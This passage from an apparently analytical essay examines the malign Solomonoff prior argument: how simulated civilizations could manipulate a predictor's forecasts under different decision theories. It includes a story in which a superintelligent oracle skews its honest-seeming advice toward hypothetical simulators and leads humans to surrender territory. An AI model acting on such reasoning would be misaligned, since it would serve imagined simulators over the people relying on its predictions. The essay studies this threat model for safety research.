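This result also depends heavily on how the predictor runs the programs. The three programs compute the same universe, so an efficient predictor might run that universe once and apply all three output rules to it. A single instance's act would then shift the prediction by 1/8, and the limit would rise from 1/24 to 1/8. At the other extreme, a predictor might run a billion copies separately, most of them in long programs with very little weight. If writing still shifted the prediction by 1/8 in total, the limit would be about 10^−10.

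### Uncertainty about the number of instances

Philosophers disagree about self-locating credence when the number of instances is uncertain. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep and someone tosses a fair coin. She wakes once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she doesn't remember the first waking during the second. Halvers say her credence in heads should still be 1/2 when she wakes. Thirders say it should be 1/3, because on average only one waking in three follows heads.

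The calculation above uses thirding, which assigns credence in proportion to the expected number of instances. Halving first assigns credence to each possible world, given that it contains at least one instance, and then divides that credence among the instances in it. In each version of the three-program test, the two rules gave the same answer.

They disagree if the civilization doesn't know which kind of predictor it faces. Suppose it thinks the predictor is equally likely to sample one program or to run all three separately. A policy of writing shifts the prediction by an average of 1/8 in both cases. The expected number of instances is 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 3 = 13/8, so writing is worthwhile if c is below 1/13.

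A thirder that finds itself existing gives credence 12/13 to the predictor that runs everything, and a halver gives it 4/5. For a causal halver, writing is worth 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1/3 × 1/8 = 2/15 before subtracting what it gives up to write, which is too high. An EDT civilization treats its choice as evidence that all its copies choose the same way, so it counts what they all give up and all their effects.

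| Decision theory | Self-locating credence | Writes if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| UDT | not used | 1/13 ≈ 0.077 |
| CDT | thirding | 1/13 ≈ 0.077 |
| CDT | halving | 2/15 ≈ 0.133 |
| EDT | halving | 1/13 ≈ 0.077 |
| EDT | thirding | 2/37 ≈ 0.054 |

To match the best policy, CDT therefore needs thirding and EDT needs halving. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats the same two pairings as the natural alternatives to choosing the best policy in advance.

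The last row of the table contains another kind of double counting. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) explains it with a version of Sleeping Beauty in which choosing Left pays 5 on heads and choosing Right pays 2 at each waking on tails. Before the toss, Left is worth 2.5 and Right 2. On waking, an evidential thirder values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3, and so chooses Right. The second waking on tails raises the thirder's credence in tails. It also doubles the payoff the thirder expects on tails, because choosing Right now is evidence of choosing Right both times.

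The match between EDT and halving is less secure than the match between CDT and thirding, because it depends on the choice being evidence only about instances with the same observations. The universal prior also contains universes with slightly different starting patterns, whose inhabitants observe slightly different things but probably reason in the same way, so an EDT civilization's decision is evidence about theirs as well. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* notes that the usual proof for evidential halvers fails when an agent's choice is evidence about what it does in other, very similar situations.

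The earlier result that causal thirders have no reason to deviate from the best policy also holds when observations vary. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* shows why. SIA, the self-indication assumption, is another name for thirding. Her agents have no memory, so their policy depends only on what they currently observe. If the policy makes one action slightly more likely after a certain observation, the change in expected utility is the sum of the small changes at every point where the agent makes that observation. A thirder weighs those points in the same proportions, so if a causal thirder could gain by deviating from a policy, a small change to the policy would improve it.

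### Influence that does not add up

In the three-program test, the effects of different instances add up. They may not in a real Solomonoff predictor, where extra weight changes the prediction very little once the civilization's programs dominate it.

Suppose an honest program has weight 1 and two programs containing the civilization each have weight 10. The civilization can control the output of both. If it writes in neither, both fail to match the data and its share of the prediction is 0. If it writes in one, its share is 10/11, or about 0.909. If it writes in both, its share is 20/21, or about 0.952. Suppose also that each instance of writing reduces the payoff by 0.1. A policy of writing is then worth 0.952 − 0.2 = 0.752, and a policy of not writing is worth 0.

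CDT doesn't endorse either policy. If the machine runs the two programs separately, an instance that expects its copy to write can add only 0.043 to the prediction, less than the 0.1 it gives up by writing, so it prefers not to write. If it expects its copy not to write, it can add 0.909, so it prefers to write. But the copy makes the same choice as the instance, so either expectation turns out to be false.

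Randomizing would solve the problem if the instances could toss separate coins. The best policy would then be to write with a probability of about 0.93, which is worth about 0.756, slightly more than writing for certain. CDT permits this policy because an instance that expects its copy to write with that probability is indifferent between writing and not writing. Although the gain is very small, the example supports Christiano's reply to Cohen, who had denied that randomizing between two policies could be worth more than the better of the two.

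However, programs that differ only in how they read out bits compute the same universe, so a coin toss lands the same way in each. Cooper and colleagues assume that actions taken at different times involve independent randomness, and they show that their results depend on this assumption. Without it, UDT recommends writing in the two-program case whenever the cost per instance is below about 0.476, but writing is a stable choice for a causal civilization only if the cost is below about 0.043. Between these figures, CDT has no stable recommendation.

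Cohen's equivalence therefore fails in a situation very close to the one Christiano described, where the same civilization lives in many machines that together dominate the prediction. The gap disappears if the predictor runs the shared universe only once. A single act then determines both outputs, so a civilization that follows causal decision theory writes, because it can see that writing raises its share from 0 to 0.952.

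### Credence in being inside a user's machine

So far, we have assumed the civilization knows that any instance of it is inside a predictor. A CDT civilization also needs a credence that a user's machine is running it, which is the factor q in the earlier spending condition. Under thirding, q depends on how many instances the civilization expects to exist inside and outside such machines. If it expects a billion simulated instances for every unsimulated one, q is almost 1.

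Thirding can't handle infinitely many instances, because no probability distribution gives equal credence to infinitely many possibilities. Christiano's inhabitants live in infinitely many Turing machines, so they would face this problem if a predictor could run all of those machines. An actual machine runs only finitely many programs, but the civilization may think there are infinitely many users, which would raise the same problem.

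One response is to apply the universal prior to self-location. Wei Dai proposed this approach, called UDASSA (universal distribution and absolute self-selection assumption), in the late 1990s but has since rejected it. An agent looks for short programs that print its own observations. Such a program probably computes a world and then picks out an observer in it, and each extra bit needed to pick out an observer halves the credence in being that observer. The credences have a finite sum even if there are infinitely many observers.

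UDASSA could make q extremely small. A program that picks out an unsimulated civilization has to specify its physics and its location. One that picks out a simulated instance has to specify the user's universe, the machine, the program running on it and the inhabitants' location in that program. If this takes 200 more bits, the simulated instance gets about 2^−200, or 6 × 10^−61, of the credence that the unsimulated civilization gets. The civilization would need about 10^60 equally simple simulated instances before it was as likely as not to be in a machine.

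The same approach can also lead to the double counting in the three-program test. Picking out one program among all those a machine runs takes roughly as many bits as the program contains, so credences within the machine will tend to follow the weights, even if the machine runs every program exactly once. A causal civilization that used UDASSA could then put too much credence on the programs where it has the most influence, compared with a policy that counts every instance's losses equally.

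The civilization's measure of simplicity also affects q. Christiano's inhabitants don't find Turing machines especially natural, so they treat the discovery that a small Turing machine describes their physics as evidence that they are simulated. If they measured simplicity with Turing machines themselves, they would have expected simple physics in an unsimulated world too, and the discovery would raise q much less.

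A civilization that follows UDT does not need self-locating credences, but it must still decide how much probability its prior gives to universes with users in them, and how much the losses of its many instances matter. A prior that favours simple worlds as strongly as UDASSA does could give the user's universe almost no weight.

A post from late 2025, *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, applies Solomonoff induction (the SI of the title) to the related question of whether conscious experience depends on the computation a brain performs or on its physics. It divides a Solomonoff model of an agent's observations into a theory of physics, a rule that translates physical states into experiences, and a pointer to the agent's location. One premise it examines is that the translation rule needs more bits if it has to recognize computations through several layers of hardware and software. If that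 is correct, UDASSA gives simulated instances even less credence. But the author suspects there may be a simple theory of what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation, which would remove most of the penalty. The post doesn't discuss decision theory and mentions malign priors only in passing, so it doesn't bear directly on whether a civilization would try to influence a predictor.

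### The unknown output rule

Cohen's main objection was that the inhabitants can't know which of 3^80 possible output rules their Turing machine follows. The figure comes from a machine with ten internal states that reads one binary symbol from each of three tapes. The machine needs an output instruction for each combination of the ten states and eight possible sets of symbols, or 80 in total. Specifying one of the roughly 1.5 × 10^38 rules takes about 127 bits.

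Cohen added that for every rule that writes a 1 in some situation, there is an equally probable rule that writes a 0 instead. If the inhabitants want the next bit to be a 1 and know nothing about the rule, every action seems to have the same expected value.

Christiano answered the symmetry argument with an example. Suppose the inhabitants know that the user's data are x and encode x1 in a beam of high-energy photons, with one frequency standing for 1 and another for 0. If the program reads the frequencies the other way round, it prints the opposite of every bit rather than x0, so it fails to match the user's first bit and loses its weight. A wrong guess therefore wastes effort but doesn't help the opposite prediction. Uncertainty about which frequency means 1 halves the chance of success, but the same uncertainty applies to the program that reads the user's camera.

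The inhabitants also don't have to guess the whole rule. Christiano pointed out that they can ignore the rules they can't control, which are the great majority, and cover many of the likeliest controllable ones at once. For example, they could store the data in an enormous number of places, or make it the most common pattern that a certain recording procedure would find, so that many different rules would pick up the same data.

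Cohen conceded that if the inhabitants write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their world, the string becomes more likely to appear in the output, because their world's output is probably simple given its physics. But Cohen still thought that such influence would be very weak and imprecise.

Under all four decision theories, uncertainty about the output rule reduces the weight of the programs in which writing has any effect. In the first version of the three-program test, this weight was 1/8. If it were 1/8,000, the causal and updateless limits would both fall by a factor of 1,000. If it were zero, no theory would recommend writing.

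If the predictor stops running programs once they make a mistake, inhabitants who are still running can infer that their output has matched the user's data or hasn't started yet. An updateless civilization doesn't use this evidence as a CDT one does, but it counts the same programs, because its policy for that stage only has effects in programs that last long enough to carry it out.

Cohen also estimated the output rule and the decision to act separately. At the end of the exchange, Cohen compared the civilization with a program that selects important predictions directly and has no inhabitants who might later lie. Cohen guessed that the direct program would take 30 bits and the civilization's route 96: 18 for inhabitants to evolve, 18 for the output not to have begun too early, 40 for good guesses about a controllable channel, 15 for the decision to imitate users' data and 5 for the decision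 to lie. After Christiano restated the question, Cohen reduced the 40 to 25, for a total of 81.

Only the last two items, which total 20 bits, concern what the inhabitants decide. Christiano took them to mean that about one civilization in a million would try, which he called "surprisingly low but not totally indefensible". If every civilization tried, those 20 bits would disappear, but the route would still take 61 bits, compared with 30 for the direct program, a disadvantage of about two billion to one.

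These figures are guesses, and Cohen gave wide ranges for most of them. Christiano thought that a program able to search many worlds for important predictions could more easily search for signals that civilizations had built to be found. Cohen tentatively thought that the programs for the two searches differ in length by only 8 to 15 bits. They disagree about which programs are short, and they would still disagree about this if they agreed about decision theory.

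## Influence when the predictor reasons about the civilization without running it

So far, the civilization could have influence only if a machine somewhere ran its program. But a user could also study the universal prior by proving or estimating facts about it. M(x1) is a sum over programs, and someone who understands a program can often tell what it prints without running it. For example, a short formula shows that a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a billion prints 500,000,000,500,000,000. If a program contains a civilization, its output may depend on what the civilization decides, so the user has to work out that decision.

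In a review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy calls the general version of this study metacosmology. It covers which universes have simple laws and produce intelligent life, and what kinds of minds and civilizations live in them. Kosoy thinks a powerful reasoner could estimate some statistical properties of the whole collection, even though nobody could predict any one of these universes in much detail. In Kosoy's story, wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being works out from theory alone what civilizations in simple universes tend to want, concludes that one of these civilizations is simulating it, and tries to satisfy the simulators' desires instead of the wizards'.

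Christiano had already suggested that estimating features of the universal prior by mathematical reasoning would lead to much the same problems as computing it. In the exchange with Kosoy, Christiano accepted that a user does better to reason about the prior than to reason in accordance with it, but still thought this a poor way to learn about the world, because the user would be working out what other agents conclude when it could learn the same lessons directly.

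The user's forecast can depend on what the user expects the civilizations to do. Suppose the programs that directly model the user's world have a total weight of 1, in arbitrary units, and print a 0 next. Other programs, with a total weight of 9, contain civilizations of a certain kind. If these civilizations write to their output channels, their programs match the user's data and print a 1 next. If they don't, their programs fail to match the data. Under M, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is therefore 0.9 if the civilizations write and 0 if they don't. A user who can't run these programs and gives probability a to the civilizations writing will forecast a 1 with probability 0.9a.

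### What each theory recommends

Suppose a civilization assigns a value of 1 to raising the user's forecast from 0 to 1, and proportionately less to smaller increases. Writing uses resources that it values at c. Because no machine runs the civilization's program, its writing has no causal effect on the forecast, so writing has a value of −c under CDT. A CDT civilization therefore keeps its resources, however small c is and however much it cares about the user's world.

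An FDT civilization considers everything that depends on the output of its decision function. This includes the output of its program and M, which is a sum over what programs print. If the user reasons accurately about the civilizations, it also includes a. An FDT civilization that shares its decision function with all the others therefore compares a forecast of 0.9 with a forecast of 0, and writes if c is below 0.9. A UDT civilization reaches the same answer by comparing policies. M is a mathematical quantity, so neither theory treats the civilization as changing it at some moment, but the decision is one of the facts that determine its value.

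An EDT civilization can have a reason to write if its choice is merely evidence about the user's estimate. Suppose it expects a to be 0.7 given that it writes and 0.2 given that it doesn't. Before subtracting c, its expected payoff is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 higher given that it writes, so it writes if c is below 0.45. Its choice is probably such evidence, because civilizations that reason alike probably make the same choice and a competent user has probably noticed what they choose.

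This evidence can disappear, however. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, discusses a donation game for 20 people who think in similar ways. Each can cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which gives the defector $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. An EDT player cooperates if confident that the others think alike, because cooperating is evidence that they will too. But if a postal worker whose predictions are almost always right tells the player that 18 of the other 19 will defect, the player's own choice provides hardly any further evidence about the others, so an EDT player defects.

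An EDT civilization could easily end up in this position. To write forecasts that match the user's data, it has to study the user closely. If it also learns the user's estimate of civilizations like itself, its choice no longer gives it evidence about that estimate, so it has no reason to write. To avoid this, it would have to learn the data without learning the estimate, or commit to writing before it looks. A UDT civilization doesn't have this problem because it evaluates its policy as if it hadn't yet learned the estimate.

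FDT has a different difficulty because it requires a logical connection between the civilization's choice and the user's reasoning. *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, a guide to a proposal for cooperation between distant civilizations, points out that FDT has no clear formalization, so nobody knows exactly how such a connection extends from perfect copies to near-copies. A user's general theory of civilizations resembles a civilization much less than a near-copy does.

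CDT can recommend writing here if the civilization gives some credence to being the prediction. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps do this even if the predictor doesn't simulate it, because whether an agent identifies with something might depend only on how that thing behaves, and an accurate prediction behaves exactly as the agent does. Suppose the user's reasoning gets the civilization's decision right 60% of the time and is a coin toss otherwise. The civilization can treat this as a 60% chance of a simulation. Thirding then gives it a credence of 0.6/1.6 = 3/8 in being the prediction, where writing would raise the forecast by 0.9 and use up nothing. Writing is worth 3/8 × 0.9 − 5/8 × c, which is positive if c is below 0.54. The best policy has the same limit, since 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

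Cooper and colleagues extend the method to more complicated dependence. In their example of twins who robbed a bank, one twin can treat each of the other's two decisions as if it came from a majority vote among three simulations of herself, and gives a credence of 6/7 to being one of the six simulations. The method works whenever the prediction varies smoothly with the agent's policy, and can fail if the prediction jumps. But the method requires the civilization to believe that it might be a step in somebody's argument, although nothing in the argument has its thoughts or experiences. A causal decision theorist can reasonably refuse to believe this, as Neal does when a predictor relies on church membership lists.

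### Whether a causal civilization would rewrite itself

CDT agents sometimes have reason to change their own decision theory, so a civilization that starts with CDT might not keep it. In an example from Oesterheld, Omega announces that it will copy the agent overnight and make the copies play the donation game the next day, for a thousand times the usual payoffs. The agent doesn't care about its copies. A CDT agent gains by committing itself before Omega copies it, as in counterfactual mugging. If it commits to cooperating, all the copies cooperate and it gets $38,000. If it makes no commitment, they all defect and it gets $5,000.

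Instead of making a separate commitment for each such problem, the agent could adopt a general rule at some time t to do, from then on, whatever it would have committed to at t. The rule only helps with copies and predictions based on the agent as it is after t, because adopting it doesn't affect any others. Oesterheld concludes that the rule gives a CDT agent no general reason to cooperate with agents elsewhere in the multiverse.

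The rule doesn't apply to the reasoning user either, however early t is. This user doesn't observe, copy or measure the civilization. The user reasons from the text of a short program, which stays the same whatever the civilization resolves to do. A CDT civilization that considered rewriting itself to follow FDT would find that the change causes nothing in the user's world and uses up resources in its own. It might still want some of FDT's habits for dealing with its neighbours, who can observe it and predict its behaviour. But a narrower rule would bring the same benefits with neighbours without using resources on distant users, so CDT recommends the narrower rule.

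Oesterheld mentions a partial exception. According to the Everett interpretation of quantum physics, the world continually splits into branches, so a commitment an agent makes today causes the behaviour of many future versions of that agent, even though those versions can't affect one another. A civilization that uses causal decision theory could coordinate its own branches this way, but the user's world isn't one of them.

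A 2025 post, *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, describes a similar limit on updatelessness. It assumes that sufficiently powerful agents would modify themselves to act much like UDT agents, but only in future decisions, and says there is no strong reason for them to ignore what they already know. A civilization could still adopt FDT or UDT because it found the philosophical arguments convincing, but not merely by following CDT.

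### A civilization that cannot compute the prior

A civilization that accepts logical dependence still has to know what to write, and the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in 2024 that it may be unable to find out. The universal prior is uncomputable and the civilization lives in a computable universe, so it can neither compute the prior nor simulate anyone who does. It can only simulate users who rely on some computable substitute. It then has to influence that substitute, which may weight programs very differently from the universal prior.

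People only use methods that give answers in a reasonable time, so a practical substitute for the universal prior would probably favour fast programs and give little weight to those that compute whole universes. According to nostalgebraist, this means civilizations can't influence the faster substitutes they can reason about, and although they can influence the universal prior, they can't reason about it well enough to steer it.

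Even a substitute that ignored running time would cause trouble if users computed it by running programs. The civilization simulates a universe in which a user's machine runs many programs. One of these computes the civilization's own universe, which contains the simulation, and so on. Each copy runs more slowly than the one containing it, because the computation also has to simulate irrelevant galaxies and run irrelevant programs.

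Suppose the civilization starts its simulation at tick T of its program, and each tick of the copy takes k ticks of the original, where k is greater than 1. The copy reaches tick t when the original reaches tick T + kt, which is always later than t. If the user's machine reads the output channel at tick 10^20 and k is 1,000, the civilization sees the simulated machine do this after tick 10^23, when it can no longer change what it wrote.

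The civilization might avoid the delay by inferring what the user will do instead of waiting for the simulation. For instance, it could guess that a program will keep reading the same output channel. But nostalgebraist thought deciding what to write there would be much harder, because the civilization would have to forecast events in the user's world over a very long time.

The delay matters much less when the user only reasons about the civilization. One commenter pointed out that the civilization can then simulate the user's fast reasoning without simulating itself. *Acausal normalcy* makes a similar point about civilizations that want to reach an agreement but can't communicate. It proposes that each civilization write out an argument about the other, instead of the endlessly nested simulations common in stories about such agreements. It uses a result called Payor's lemma to show that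 these arguments can be finite.

Let □x mean that x is provable. The lemma applies to any statement x for which □(□x → x) → x is provable. In words, x is true if one can prove that a proof of x would make x true. Such a statement is itself provable, in six steps:

1. x → (□x → x), by ordinary logic.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because a proof of x can be extended to a proof of what follows from x in step 1.
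3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because step 4 has just been proved.
6. x, from steps 3 and 5.

For example, x could be the statement that two civilizations both keep an agreement. If each keeps it whenever it can prove □x → x, the lemma shows that both will, without having to simulate anything or reason forever about each other's reasoning. *Acausal normalcy* applies this to norms that many civilizations would be glad to share. A user doesn't want to be manipulated, so the lemma doesn't settle what happens when one side is trying to mislead the other.

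### Approximations and fixed points

A commenter replied to nostalgebraist that competent agents in the civilization would approximate the prior as well as they could, so it is reasonable to start by treating their approximation as exact. In response, nostalgebraist compared the problem to singular perturbations in applied mathematics. Mathematicians often solve a simple problem first and then add a small complication of size ε. A tiny ε usually changes the solution only slightly, but in a singular problem any ε above zero changes the solution qualitatively.

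The equation εx² + x = 1 is a simple example. If ε is 0, the only solution is x = 1. If ε is 0.01, there is a solution at about 0.99 and another at about −101, which goes to negative infinity as ε shrinks to 0. One of nostalgebraist's examples is the thin boundary layer of air around an aircraft's wing. The layer takes up almost no space, but leaving it out of a model makes the calculated forces on the wing badly wrong.

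If civilizations could consult the universal prior itself, the prior would contain programs that contained the same prior, and the regress would end after one level. If they use an approximation, the prior inside their simulation differs from the one outside. It contains different programs, whose inhabitants may use a still rougher approximation, and so on. If each level adds an error of 1%, the total error could be as large as the prior itself after a hundred levels. Whether the series converges is unknown, and nostalgebraist complains that the idealized version hides this question.

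Another commenter observed that a single program can approximate M from below and converge to it in the limit. But no computable test shows how close the approximation is at a given time, so a civilization wouldn't know when to trust it.

The first commenter accepted the comparison with singular problems but doubted that this was one. A chess program has to consider what its opponent expects it to do, what it expects the opponent to expect, and so on. No computer can follow this to the end, but a program can play quite well by treating moves beyond a certain depth as random. The commenter then imagined ten experts competing for a government's trust. Each can guess what will impress the officials without building a copy of the government. Someone else objected that the other nine can make the same guesses, so each expert has to think about all of them. The first commenter replied that this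 is an ordinary game, which the best player will win.

These replies show that rough models of the deeper levels are sometimes enough. The method works in chess because even random play tends to go better from a good position than from a bad one. Nobody in the discussion showed that anything similar holds for civilizations and users, so the comparison makes influence plausible but doesn't show that a civilization could achieve it.

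Reflective oracles offer a more exact treatment of self-reference. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Suppose a program asks whether it is more likely to print a 1 than a 0, then prints the opposite of what the answer suggests. Any fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle therefore answers yes or no with equal probability, which makes the two bits equally likely, and the rules allow either answer in a tie. Consistent oracles exist for much the same reason that rock-paper-scissors has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random. In the discussion under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano said that a user with a reflective oracle in place of Solomonoff induction seems to have the same problem with manipulation.

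A sceptic in the discussion of nostalgebraist's objection replied that a consistent answer can exist without the civilization having any control over it. If the civilization sees a forecast of its own behaviour and does the opposite, the oracle has to randomize, so the civilization can only send random bits. If it does what the oracle forecasts, many different forecasts may be consistent, and nothing in the setup determines which one the oracle gives.

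The commenter who defended the approximations answered that pure noise is a special case. If there are 2^100 possible messages and only two are consistent, the oracle has narrowed the choice by 99 bits. The sceptic then suggested that a forecast can be informative only about things that don't depend on it. The commenter pointed out that the equilibria of ordinary games often narrow down what the players will do, even though each player's choice depends on the other's. The sceptic conceded this but still wanted to see a formal model.

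In the manipulation argument, the civilization wants the user to expect the message it actually writes. It therefore has no wish to defy a forecast of its own behaviour, and a consistent answer can include a definite message. The user, however, has a reason to do the opposite of what the civilization expects. Suppose relying on the predictor is worth 1 to the user if the civilizations don't write and −9 if they do, while ignoring it is worth 0. Suppose also that the civilizations, acting as one, gain 1 if they write and the user relies on the predictor, and that writing reduces their payoff by 0.1 whatever the user does.

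If the civilizations always wrote, the user would ignore the predictor, so they would have no reason to write. If they never wrote, the user would rely on it, which would give them a strong reason to start. In the only equilibrium, the civilizations write 10% of the time and the user relies on the predictor 10% of the time. Writing then gains the civilizations 0.1 on average, which only offsets the 0.1 they give up to write, so they end up no better off than if they had done nothing. The user's expected payoff is 0, compared with 1 if nobody tried to manipulate the predictor.

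### A user who follows only general trends

A civilization that acts alone can't influence a user who reasons only about what such civilizations generally do. As nostalgebraist observed, such a user will never notice an exception. Suppose a million civilizations hold equal shares of the 9 units of weight in the earlier example, and the user expects none of them to write. If one writes anyway, M changes, because 0.000009 units of weight now support a 1. But the user's estimate stays at 0, because it comes from the general argument and not from computing M.

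FDT doesn't treat the civilization as an exception. If all million civilizations have the same decision function, the function has one output, and an accurate argument about the general trend is an argument about that output. The choice is then between a forecast of 0.9 and a forecast of 0. An EDT civilization can reach the same conclusion by treating its choice as evidence about the others. (nostalgebraist went on to argue that the same reasoning favours restraint, which a later section covers.)

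The civilizations don't all have to reason alike. Suppose only a tenth of them share the decision function and the rest never write. Programs whose inhabitants don't write fail to match the user's data and are eliminated, so 0.9 units of weight support a 1 and the honest programs' 1 unit supports a 0. The user's forecast is 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. If only one civilization in a thousand shares the function, the forecast is about 0.009. In each case, an FDT civilization that counts only its own losses should write if c is below the forecast.

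However, the civilizations can influence the user's prediction only if the user's argument follows their actual reasons. A user might instead rely on a rule of thumb, such as that most agents mind their own business, and expect few of them to write. This estimate would be the same whatever their decision function returned, so even an FDT civilization has no influence over it. The user also has to infer what the civilizations would write. Kosoy's summoned being has only a rough estimate of their desires, which may be enough to choose between broad plans but not to predict a particular string of bits.

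### Objections to logical dependence

An FDT civilization has to ask how M would differ if its decision function returned something else. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that such questions have clear answers. He points out that mathematicians reason from false assumptions in proofs by contradiction. In those proofs, whatever follows from the assumption counts as true under it, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT worked this way, a civilization whose function in fact returns "write" would conclude that returning "don't write" would have made the user's forecast both 0 and 0.9.

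Schwarz also argues that the supposition makes an agent's beliefs incoherent. The agent presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, but some elementary facts entail that the supposition is false. The agent is then certain of those facts without being certain of what follows from them, which breaks the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that they can adapt a theorem deriving expected utility from simpler rules of preference, but the theorem assumes that suppositions keep beliefs coherent.

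It is also unclear how far the supposition extends. Schwarz asks whether FDT's answers to other decision problems would have stayed the same if it had answered one problem differently. A civilization with a billion possible users needs to know this to tell whether it is weighing one small sacrifice or a billion of them.

Schwarz suggests that agents could instead suppose that they are the kind of agent who makes a certain choice, which is an ordinary possibility. That supposition may be enough for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor responds to what a person is like. It is less useful to the civilization, because a program's output is a mathematical fact that doesn't vary with what kind of agent anyone is. The civilization can suppose that it lives in some other program whose inhabitants do write, but the predictor's sum already includes that program. The logical route therefore depends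 more than Newcomb's problem does on the part of FDT that its inventors admit they haven't worked out.

EDT avoids impossible suppositions because it only uses the probabilities of various estimates given that the civilization writes. But it still needs probabilities for mathematical facts that the civilization hasn't worked out, including what its own program prints. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* says there is no satisfactory theory of this kind of uncertainty, and that this gap is also a problem for the usual conception of UDT.

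Some of Schwarz's objections concern what FDT recommends. In one example, a person knows that having children would make them miserable, but believes their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the person would probably not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, even though the person already exists and their choice can't change that. The civilization is in a similar position, because it gives up resources for the sake of an estimate that its act can't affect. Schwarz finds some of FDT's recommendations insane, but admits in discussing a blackmail case that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

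Schwarz would rather get the benefits of cooperation by designing CDT agents that care about others. Two prisoners who each value the other's freedom as much as their own will both stay silent, since silence shortens the other's sentence. Caring about others doesn't help the civilization, because its writing has no effect on the user.

*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* raises the question of whether powerful civilizations would follow UDT at all. The post describes UDT as "malign in about the same sense as the Solomonoff prior", because a UDT agent that starts from something like the universal prior is subject to what the post calls a tax to other universes. It suggests that agents subject to this tax from the start are unlikely to dominate their own universe, and that agents that learn about their world before committing themselves will do better. The post gives no model of this competition,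 but if it is right, most civilizations able to study other universes would have updated on a great deal of evidence first.

This would weaken the logical route but not rule it out. An EDT agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging because its evidence rules out the branch that would benefit, but a civilization's observations need not rule out the user's universe. An EDT civilization that believes in other universes can update on everything it knows about its own and still treat its choice as evidence about what users in those universes expect. Competition would also do little to eliminate civilizations that give up very few resources. One that gives up the output of ten stars out of a whole galaxy is hardly at a disadvantage against a rival that gives up nothing.

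## Civilizations that simulate the predictor's user

A civilization could build many copies of the user's situation in its own universe instead of searching for a channel that the predictor might read. A user who suspected this might conclude that it was probably in one of the copies and act to please whoever had built them. This works only if the simulators have a reason to build the copies and the user has a reason to do what the simulators want, and decision theory bears on both.

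### An oracle's advice about a war

Matolcsi (2024) presents the idea as a story in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. Humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that always gives its honest best prediction. When a neighbouring alien civilization demands territory, the humans ask the oracle how likely their President is to approve of the outcome ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if they concede.

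By any normal calculation, the humans would win the war, and the aliens' demands are unjust, so war looks better. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle answering an important question takes little compute, because the simulators can leave out the humans and supply only the oracle's observations. There could therefore be millions of simulated oracles for every real one, and the most likely purpose of these simulations is to influence real oracles that reason in this way. The oracle then calculates that the aliens' values are more common among civilizations than human values. It infers that the simulators will probably show it an approving President after a concession and a disapproving one after a war. It therefore predicts that the President will approve of a concession, and the humans give up their planets.

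Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose the oracle has a credence of 0.999 that it is in such a simulation, and that the real President would approve of a war with probability 0.9 and of a concession with probability 0.2. The oracle then forecasts approval with probability 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 for war and 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.9992 for a concession.

Several readers objected that the oracle can't know what simulators want. One suggested that humans who had won the war might be running their own simulations to counteract the others. If every reward is as likely as its opposite, the rewards cancel out. Matolcsi replied that all simulators want the user to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators value and serves those values. The cancellation would also have to be almost exact. If 51% of the simulations reward a concession and 49% reward a war, the two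 forecasts are about 0.51 and 0.49, and the oracle still recommends conceding.

A more serious difficulty for the simulators is that the humans may not share the oracle's credence. In the story, a farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate a poor farmer's life in detail just to deceive an oracle. The oracle accepts that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. Suppose that for each real universe there are 1,000 simulations of the oracle alone and one simulation of everybody. The oracle's chance of being in a simulation is then 1,001 in 1,002, while the farmer's is 1 in 2. The humans would be wrong to adopt the oracle's forecast, even though it follows correctly from the oracle's evidence.

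### Adversaria and Predictoria

The oracle counts simulations, which makes no sense if there are infinitely many. A Solomonoff predictor weighs them by the length of the programs that pick them out, and Matolcsi considers this the main difference between the story and Christiano's argument. Wyeth's 2025 post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* examines the Solomonoff version using two imaginary universes, Predictoria and Adversaria. Someone in Predictoria uses the universal prior. Adversaria is a simple universe, and its inhabitants want to influence Predictoria, so they simulate its important decision-makers and alter each simulation just after a decision.

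Wyeth used to doubt that this was an attack, reasoning that if the universal prior gives a high probability to simulators who interfere, perhaps the user should believe it. Wyeth's view changed because Solomonoff prediction does not assume that its data come from a predictor's sensors. The prior does not favor programs that read their output from sensors over programs that read it from, say, the inside of a star. The program for the real Predictoria therefore needs extra bits to single out the user's sensors, as in Christiano's version. The inhabitants of Adversaria simulate only decision-makers, so a program that points to one of their simulations saves many of those bits.

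The number of simulations may also matter. In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai supposed that both universes have the same physics and that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria. Each is a full-scale physical reconstruction with hidden nanobots that can influence crucial events. The program for the real Predictoria consists of the physics, the starting conditions and a pointer to the planet. The program for a simulation has the same physics, but with Adversaria's starting conditions and a pointer to the simulation. As before, the civilization and its technology add nothing to the program's length. If the starting conditions and pointers are about equally long in both programs, each simulation has about the same weight as the real planet, and together the simulations outweigh it by about a trillion to one.

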